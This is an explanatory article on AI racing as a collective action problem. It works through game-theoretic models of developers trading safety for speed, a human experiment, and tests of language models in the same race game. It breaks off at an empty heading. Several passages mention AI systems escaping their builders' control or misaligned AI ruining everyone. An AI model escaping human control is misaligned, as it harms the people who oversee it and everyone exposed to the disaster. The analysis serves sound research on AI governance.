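# Collective action problems in AI development, and the dispute over who "we" are in arguments for racing

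## What is a collective action problem, and who is racing in AI?

Companies and governments that work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often defend their speed with some version of "if we slow down, they will win." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere," according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Brookings, a Washington research institute, raised the same concern in the title of a 2026 discussion, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* People who reason this way are making a racing argument, the claim that some party should build advanced AI faster because a rival will otherwise build it first.

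A racing argument rests on two claims. The first is that the rival will keep going whatever "we" do, so holding back would give up the lead without improving safety. The second, which is easier to miss, is that the speaker and audience belong to a single group that can decide to slow down and that wins or loses together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the first claim, arguing that Chinese labs learn so much from American ones that a slower leader would also slow its followers. The AI researcher Katja Grace is among those who have questioned the second by asking who "we" refers to.

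### Careful or rush

A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what seems sensible to it, and all end up worse off than they could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes it from a coordination problem, where people want the same thing and only lack information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral but go to different churches. In a collective action problem, the parties' interests conflict, or the parties believe they do. The definition deliberately includes mistaken beliefs, so two rivals who would each gain from caution can still face such a problem if both wrongly think that rushing benefits them.

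*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea of a collective action problem to AI companies. Under the social theorist Jon Elster's definition, each party must do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The paper loosens this condition so that each party need only do better by not cooperating "given what we expect others will do." The looser definition includes companies that would gladly be careful if they trusted one another, as well as companies that would cut corners in any case.

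Game theorists tell such cases apart by looking for equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may be bad for everyone in it, and a situation may have more than one. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful and rushing. The numbers below show how good each outcome is, all things considered, with A's number first.

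| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both rushing is therefore the only equilibrium, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The game's name comes from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker later told about two suspects who are each tempted to confess.

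Enforcement solves a prisoner's dilemma, but trust does not, because a side that is certain the other will be careful still gains by rushing. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 point for rushing makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. However, someone must be able to detect rushing and impose the penalty, and policing uses resources that the parties would have kept if they had held back voluntarily.

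If the reward for rushing alone drops from 4 to 2.5 and the other rewards stay the same, a side that expects the other to be careful now prefers to be careful too (3 against 2.5), while a side that expects the other to rush still prefers to rush (2 against 1). This is a stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It is also called an assurance game. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2004), allows the name even when, as here, a side does slightly better rushing alone than when both rush. There are two equilibria, one where both sides are careful and one where both rush, and both sides prefer the careful one.

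Each side needs assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will be careful. With these payoffs, a side that sees a fifty-fifty chance of its rival being careful expects 2 from being careful and 2.25 from rushing, so it rushes. It must be more than two-thirds sure of its rival before being careful is the better choice. Two developers who both want to be careful can therefore both reasonably decide to rush.

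In the game of chicken, the reward for rushing alone is again 4, but the payoff when both rush falls from 2 to 0. The name comes from two drivers who speed toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each side does better to be careful if it expects the other to rush (1 rather than 0), and to rush if it expects the other to be careful (4 rather than 3). There are two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random, and in both, one side rushes and the other gives way. Assuring each other of care doesn't help, because a driver who is sure that the other will swerve drives straight on. The sides have to settle who yields, for example by taking turns or following a rule that both accept.

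Askell and colleagues think five conditions favor cooperation, and four of them change the payoffs in the same table. Large gains when both companies are careful raise the 3s. The 1 rises if a company loses little by being careful alone, and the 4 falls if it gains little by rushing alone. Heavy losses for everyone when both rush lower the 2s. The fifth condition, trust, affects only how likely each company thinks the other is to be careful.

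There is no collective action problem if both sides prefer everyone rushing to everyone being careful, because rushing then leaves neither worse off. Game theorists call this deadlock. A game that is a deadlock in each round can still be a dilemma over many rounds. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, but unsafe players accumulate a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

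Writers on AI disagree over which game the competition resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) as a prisoner's dilemma, and then disputes it. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), hold that a race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) is a stag hunt. They argue that if building it might lead to war or an uncontrollable system, the United States and China would both prefer that neither build it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, so one industry can contain all three. The answer may also depend on how dangerous the technology is. In Fudenberg and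 Koh's formal model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing and restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

### Free-riding

Many collective action problems are problems of free-riding. A member of a group gets most of its benefit from what the others contribute, and gives up more by contributing than it gets back from its own contribution. It can then reason that its choice won't determine whether the group secures the shared benefit, and so decline to contribute. Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length treatment of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that it worsens as groups grow. David Hume had made the same point two centuries earlier, with the example that two neighbors can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot. Olson also described how groups can get around the problem by offering private benefits to those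 who take part, as a union does when it offers its members cheaper insurance.

Safety research and restraint are both shared goods of this kind. When one developer pays for research and publishes a better way to test models, rivals that spent nothing can use it too. Restraint means holding back, much as factories limit pollution. If most developers go slowly, everyone has more time to prepare, including a developer that doesn't slow down and gains ground on the rest.

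Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, which by Olson's reasoning should make cooperation easier. A few of them might even gain enough from safety research to fund it by themselves. But an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes that these contributors cannot punish free riders by withdrawing the good without harming themselves. A developer that dropped its safety work to punish a rival would make its own systems less safe.

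Besides free-riding, "they will win" can also mean what the philosopher Philip Pettit called foul dealing, where a lone defector exploits the others' cooperation and leaves them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. His example is disarmament, where a single holdout can subjugate everyone who has given up their weapons. The prisoner's dilemma in the table has this feature, since the side that is careful alone gets 1, less than the 2 it would get if both rushed. People who fear being that side are worried about being dominated, and an appeal to do their fair share does not address that.

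### The parties and what they fear

Both companies and states are racing in AI. The companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Mint's *America versus China* names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the Chinese companies that are catching up. The main states are the United States and China. An American developer is in both races, against other American companies and, as part of "America," against China. The remedies differ because no authority can penalize the United States and China the way a government can penalize companies on its own territory. Askell and colleagues caution, however, that AI companies can generally relocate with ease, so countries may end up competing to offer the lightest rules.

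American officials mostly say they fear losing. President Trump opposes slowing down and says that "whoever wins AI wins," as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," meaning AI under the influence of the People's Republic of China. According to Mint, Beijing responded to Trump by warning that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern. Chinese experts expressed a fear of containment to the state-run newspaper Global Times. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that these experts think the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to are both trying to hold China back.

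The heads of the companies have more mixed worries. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears both AI advancing faster than its safeguards and a Chinese lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of humans losing control of AI systems and of one person or company gaining too much power. But analysts at the research firm PitchBook, cited by Mint, call the companies' safety appeals "tactical market strategies."

Taken at face value, these fears change different payoffs in the table. Someone who fears a rival's lead would lower the 1, the payoff for being careful alone. Someone who fears losing control of AI would lower the 2 for mutual haste, and probably also the 4 for being hasty alone, since a system that escapes its builder's control is of little use to the builder. If the 4 falls below 3 and the 2 falls below 1, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary,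 ranked the risks the other way when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," alignment being the work of making AI do what people intend. Much of the dispute over racing is therefore about which disaster is worse and how likely each one is.

Treating a company or a country as one player is a simplification. A company's leaders, staff and investors may want different things. Askell and colleagues often model companies as motivated only by profit in order to study a bad case, but they don't believe this is true, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, left Anthropic in 2026 before his stock options vested. According to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, he wrote that the two companies were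 "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His use of "our" set him apart from the company he had just left.

States are even more divided, because they contain many agencies and publics. In September 2026, while several American AI executives were calling for a slower pace, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would give up the country's edge over China and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead of China, but he said that the labs should be accountable for what they create. Somebody has to weigh these views against one another before "the United States" can be assigned a single set of payoffs.

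Internal divisions can also produce choices that no faction wanted. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a hungry person as two "subagents," one concerned with health and the other with taste. Both would rather have sherbet than nothing, but if each insists on its favorite, the person buys nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma suggests that this model may fit corporations and governments, whose internal fights are often public.

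Whether a collective action problem exists can depend on who counts as a party. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies waging it, but it benefits their customers. Climate change is one for nations, which persist through time and all end up worse off than if all had cut emissions. It may not be one for individuals, because the old and rich who burn the fuel will largely escape the harm, while the young and the poor of later generations will bear it. The harm from an AI safety failure would likewise fall partly on people who neither built nor bought the system, including some not yet born. An analysis that counts only frontier developers as players leaves these people out.

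## How can careful developers end up in a race none of them wants?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival developers will give up to stay ahead of one another. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two teams that can see each other

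Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

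A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity." A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. No team in the model wants a disaster, and every team would most like to win with full precautions.

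Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower is indifferent when

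s(1 − e) = s − D, which simplifies to s = D/e.

If the leader is any safer than this, the follower does better by undercutting it. If the leader is less safe, it takes more risk than it needs to in order to win. The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for a field of any size, with D as the gap between the top two teams. With a lead of 0.2, the rule gives the following results.

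| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both teams start with full precautions. The leader would win, which is worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. But the follower can overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its expected payoff to almost 0.8. The leader can get back in front by cutting its own safety slightly, and the follower then cuts again. The cuts stop when the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, because the follower no longer gains by going lower. The leader still wins, but the outcome is now worth only 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower, 60 percent less for each than with full precautions.

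The leader never gains by cutting safety first in this race. It cuts because the follower would otherwise overtake it, so a sincere promise of care from the leader would not prevent the race. A longer lead would help, as would a follower that minds losing less. When enmity is total (e = 1), the follower gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or a disaster occurs, so it has nothing to lose by risking a disaster. The race is therefore one that nobody wants only when e is below 1.

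### More teams and more information

To model races with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is high, but when µ is low, a team can gain more by skipping precautions than by being capable. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

The paper compares teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. It describes the last case as close to the state of AI research at the time, because organizations knew what money and talent they had but didn't know how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

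A team in complete ignorance has a 1-in-n chance of winning against n − 1 others. If it trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But trimming also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and this added risk equals the amount trimmed divided by n. The expected gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

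The paper also has formulas for the other two cases. With µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More teams mean more danger here because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With µ = 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 in a field of two and 0.33 in a field of five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, because then the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. In that case, at µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

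More information can make the race more dangerous, which surprised the authors. In the first column, two teams that know neither team's capability take full precautions, because neither can tell whether the race is close enough for a small cut in precautions to matter. If they learn that they are almost tied, both cut precautions deeply. Knowing no one's capability is never more dangerous than knowing one's own or everyone's, but knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own when both µ and enmity are low. At µ = 0.2 and e = 0.2, for example, two teams run a 67 percent risk if they know both capabilities and an 89 percent risk if each knows only its own.

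Secrecy would be an awkward policy to draw from this because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can get in the way of the trust rivals need to agree on anything safer than the equilibrium. They put more weight on encouraging teams to merge and on lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

### Short races and long ones

The teams in that model choose their level of safety only once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race over many rounds and found that the outcome depends heavily on how far away the prize is. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for safety and moves at speed 1, or skips it and moves at a higher speed, v, but risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of a setback is p for a developer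 that is unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one that is unsafe in only some.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, which shows which strategies spread through a population. Its 100 developers race one another in pairs. Rather than calculate an equilibrium, they tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally they change strategy at random. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

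When a large prize is close, the small benefits along the way hardly matter. Two developers split the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but if both are unsafe, they reach it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe when v(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/v.

Safe habits spread only if the risk is higher than that. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, an unsafe developer earns on average three times as much as a safe one, before accounting for speed (v) and risk (p). Safe habits therefore take over only when 3v(1 − p) is less than 1, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

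If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. In the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, developers would all be better off working safely but drift into unsafe development. Above 78 percent, they stay safe without any rules. Below 33 percent, unsafe development earns them more on average, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could reduce welfare, which in this model means the developers' average payoff. The thresholds stay the same if a setback also hurts the other racers, but a regulator who counted harm to people outside the race would have reason to step in at lower levels of risk.

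In a short race, a conditionally safe developer still falls behind an unsafe rival. By the time it responds, the rival is ahead, and matching the rival's speed does not close the gap. In a long race, the benefits of each round outweigh the distant prize, and both safe and conditionally safe developers can outperform unsafe ones. Under some conditions in a long race, developers may even stay safe when they would all earn more by taking risks, and the authors suggest encouraging risk-taking in those cases.

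A competitor can also gain from waiting even if its rival offers nothing in return. Fudenberg and Koh describe another model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), as a race to deploy a risky technology in which waiting allows further learning. Each competitor has to weigh the benefit of learning more against the danger of being second.

### A race without a finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, firms may race even though there is no prize at the end. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). Development costs nothing. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

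Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing and which neither firm can change. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that line, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the likelihood rises or stays the same as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firm pauses beyond the line, its existing system stays dangerous until safety research catches up. In this model, pacing means staying at the line as it advances at speed g.

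The outcome depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. (Where the risk rises over time, the authors convert it into the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.) Two firms that both race move faster by 1 − g than two that both pace, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth. If λ is smaller than this, both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for disaster. Neither will settle for pacing forever, because either can secure the value of racing whatever the other does. The firms then have no collective action problem between themselves, though their racing may still be a problem for the public. The model counts only the profits a disaster would destroy, and the authors note that firms that also cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

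At a higher λ, both firms would rather pace. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets no restraint in return, so it is still an equilibrium for both to race until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above the higher cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

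One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. For two firms that start level on the safety line, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of starting profit and racing forever is worth 0.345. Yet a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival races throughout, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing, which leaves each with about 14 percent less than it would get if both paced.

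Two firms can hold each other to pacing without a government if each paces for as long as the other does and races forever once the other stops. This works whenever pacing is worth at least as much to both firms as racing, provided the hazard has a low enough ceiling to make the threat of endless racing credible. If one firm gets ahead, it can wait for the other to catch up, and then both can pace. But if they are already too far past the safety line, waiting is not worth it and they keep racing. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all widen the range in which pacing can hold. Safety research alone may not end the race, though. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

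Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's progress only when it releases a system, which happens some time after the system is built. During this delay, a firm that races in secret gains a lead before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. In the middle range of risk, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. They therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work inside companies and report on systems that are not yet public.

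This appears to contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous, but the results differ because of how often competitors get to choose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close can use that information only to decide how much safety to cut. When firms choose repeatedly and can see each other's progress, they can also respond if a rival speeds up, which gives each a reason not to. An industry that releases new systems several times a year looks more like the case of repeated choices, although a final sprint for an unbeatable lead could look more like a single choice. Nobody has measured α, β or λ for AI companies, so it is unknown whether they are in the range where the model allows pacing.

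### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved when Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had them play a game of this type. Han also led the work on *To regulate or not*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round they chose between Safe, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each round also paid the player a small amount.

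| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all of its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

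The loser faced no such risk, and the winner's setback did not harm the loser. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, one team's disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The experiment can therefore show how people treat a risk to themselves under competition, but not how they would treat a catastrophe they share with their rivals.

Two players who always choose Safe can expect about 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each at the lowest level of risk, 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest. Mutual safety is clearly better at the two higher levels, but either player can gain by deviating from it. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds breaks the tie and takes the whole prize. Even at the highest level of risk, that one choice has only a 10 percent chance of causing a setback, and it raises the player's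 expected winnings from 59 units to about 99. The rule for ties may therefore explain some of the unsafe play.

Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent, and that each person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. Neither prediction held up. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels. The researchers later added a group at 10 percent risk, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the table of averages is clear.) This group played later, and 69 percent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group at 60 percent risk. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and the course of the race, the difference between risk levels was no longer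 statistically significant.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a participant did next. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results show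 only associations. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition.

The researchers then built an evolutionary model in which players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy their rival. If players imitate success fairly strongly, the model predicts that those who start safe and then copy will dominate at the highest level of risk. The participants chose Safe far less often than that. The model comes close to their choices only when success has little influence on which strategies spread and random changes are common, so in the model, much of what people did is noise.

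### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, a group that included Domingos and Han repeated the game with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the 340 people. Each model played 30 two-player races against itself, ten at each level of risk, which gave 60 player records per model.

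Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human average at 54 percent.

A model with an average close to the human one can still play quite differently from people, and the models also differed widely from one another. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose it 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level, while Gemini-3-Flash's rate fell from 100 percent at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest. Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. They found all 11 among the human players, but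 every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

When the researchers described a model's company executive as cautious or fond of risk, the share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious, so a model's choices in this game are weak evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven models may well do better, but they did not take the same test, so a low rate of Unsafe choices is not good evidence that they were being cautious.

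Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model showed the steady rise that *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest. However, the payments in each round also changed with the number of players, so the races don't isolate the effect of adding players.

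### What the models take for granted

All of these models fix the list of players in advance. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, but teams in their model can't merge, and no new team can appear. This limitation matters most when restraint rests on a threat. Two firms may each hold back because the other would race if they didn't, but that threat doesn't restrain a third firm that arrives later. The models also keep enmity fixed, although a long race could increase it and working together could reduce it.

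Most of the models also have a single large prize for finishing first. In the experiment, the prize was 100 units, while two unsafe players could each earn only about 18 from nine rounds. A winner-take-all prize makes racing more attractive, but less so when the prize is far in the future, as the long races showed. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, however, can get stuck in a race with no prize at all, because each earns more when it is ahead of its rival. AI developers could therefore still be in a race even if AI has no finish line.

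Each model represents the trade-off between speed and safety differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. In Han and colleagues' model, safe developers are slower and also pay extra. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot do safety research themselves and can only wait for it. None of these models allows for safety work that also improves a product, such as testing that finds dangerous faults and also makes a system more reliable for customers.

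Suppose that in the two-team race, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only a fraction, k, of a unit. To win, the follower must now set its safety below s − D/k, because each cut in safety raises its score by less. It is indifferent when s = D/(ke), so halving k has the same effect as halving enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when k is one-half, and to 1 when k is one-fifth. Armstrong and colleagues similarly propose steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Rivals who do this can become safer without trusting or liking each other more.

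## Is it in each side's own interest to race?

The fact that AI companies and governments are hurrying does not show that hurrying serves them. Katja Grace compares them to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so they won't win anything however well they play. In April 2026 she offered a second comparison, a Trojan horse race in which several cities haul wooden horses through their own gates. Each city fears that its enemies will get such a prize first, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers.

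Whether racing actually serves each side's interests matters because people use racing arguments to justify putting others at risk and to dismiss talks with rivals as hopeless. A rival that gains from speed has little reason to negotiate, but one that has misjudged its interests may change course when it sees better evidence.

### Three games

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes three games in which two players each choose whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and each player has 10 units to lose.

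In her arms race, a player that builds alone takes everything the other has, so it gains 9 after costs and the other loses 10. If both build, each spends 1 and gains nothing. Building is better whatever the other player does, which makes each round a prisoner's dilemma.

In her suicide race, either player destroys everything by building. A builder loses 11, and a player that abstains while the other builds loses 10. A player has no reason to build just because its rival does, since that would only add the cost of building to its losses.

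The safety-or-suicide race lies between these two. Any building brings ruin to both players with probability p, and if they survive, the rules of the arms race apply. A lone builder therefore expects

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p.

If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player that abstains while the other builds gets −10 whatever p is, since it loses everything either to the disaster or to its rival. If neither builds, both get 0.

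| Chance of ruin (p) | Build alone | Both build | Abstain while rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −3 | −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Abstain |

Grace works out only the 50 percent case, but her payoffs also determine where the game changes. If the rival abstains, building is worth more than abstaining (0) only when p is below 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is worth more than abstaining (−10) only when p is below 90 percent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, abstaining is better whatever the rival does.

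Within the stag hunt range, as the danger rises, the confidence a player needs that its rival will abstain falls quickly. A player should abstain if it thinks the chance of its rival abstaining is above (9 − 10p)/(10p), where p is the chance of ruin. This threshold falls from 80 percent when p is 50 percent to 29 percent when p is 70 percent.

Grace made up these numbers for illustration, and she notes that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. Suppose ruin is worth −100 while being conquered is still worth −10. Building alone is then worth 9 − 110p, so it is worthwhile only if p, the chance of ruin, is below about 8 percent. The upper threshold stays at 90 percent, because a player that abstains suffers the same ruin if its rival's AI goes wrong.

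Critics of the Trojan horse image make the same point. Soldiers hidden in a horse would ruin only the city that let them in, but a rival's misaligned AI would also ruin those who had built nothing. The objection is sound, though Grace's third game already allows for it. This shared risk gives a player a reason to build only if its rival is certain to build.

The objection also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. In Grace's game, p is the same whether one player builds or both do. If each project instead has a separate chance p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin with two projects is 1 − (1 − p)². With ruin counted as a loss of 100, building when a rival is already building is then worse than holding back once p exceeds about 9 percent. So even a country convinced that its rival will race has to consider whether joining in would add to the danger.

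In another of Grace's models, players choose how to divide their effort between safety and speed, rather than just whether to build, and part of each player's safety work also helps the other. In one example, an unsafe AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed, has a 5 percent chance of spoiling even a good outcome, and gets half the benefit of the player's safety work. The player's best choice in this example is to work only on safety, even though doing so reduces its own chance of winning from 50 percent to zero.

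A rough calculation shows why. It counts an excellent future as 1 and anything else as 0, and assumes that getting half the benefit of full safety halves both risks. If both sides race, the player's victory is worth 0.86 and the rival's about 0.82, for an average of 0.84. If the player works only on safety, the rival always wins, but its AI goes wrong 7 percent of the time instead of 14, and the outcome is worth about 0.88. On these assumptions, racing at full speed is better only if the rival gets less than about 16 percent of the benefit of the player's safety work. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and she uses them mainly to show that the answer is sensitive to the numbers.

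### The case for racing

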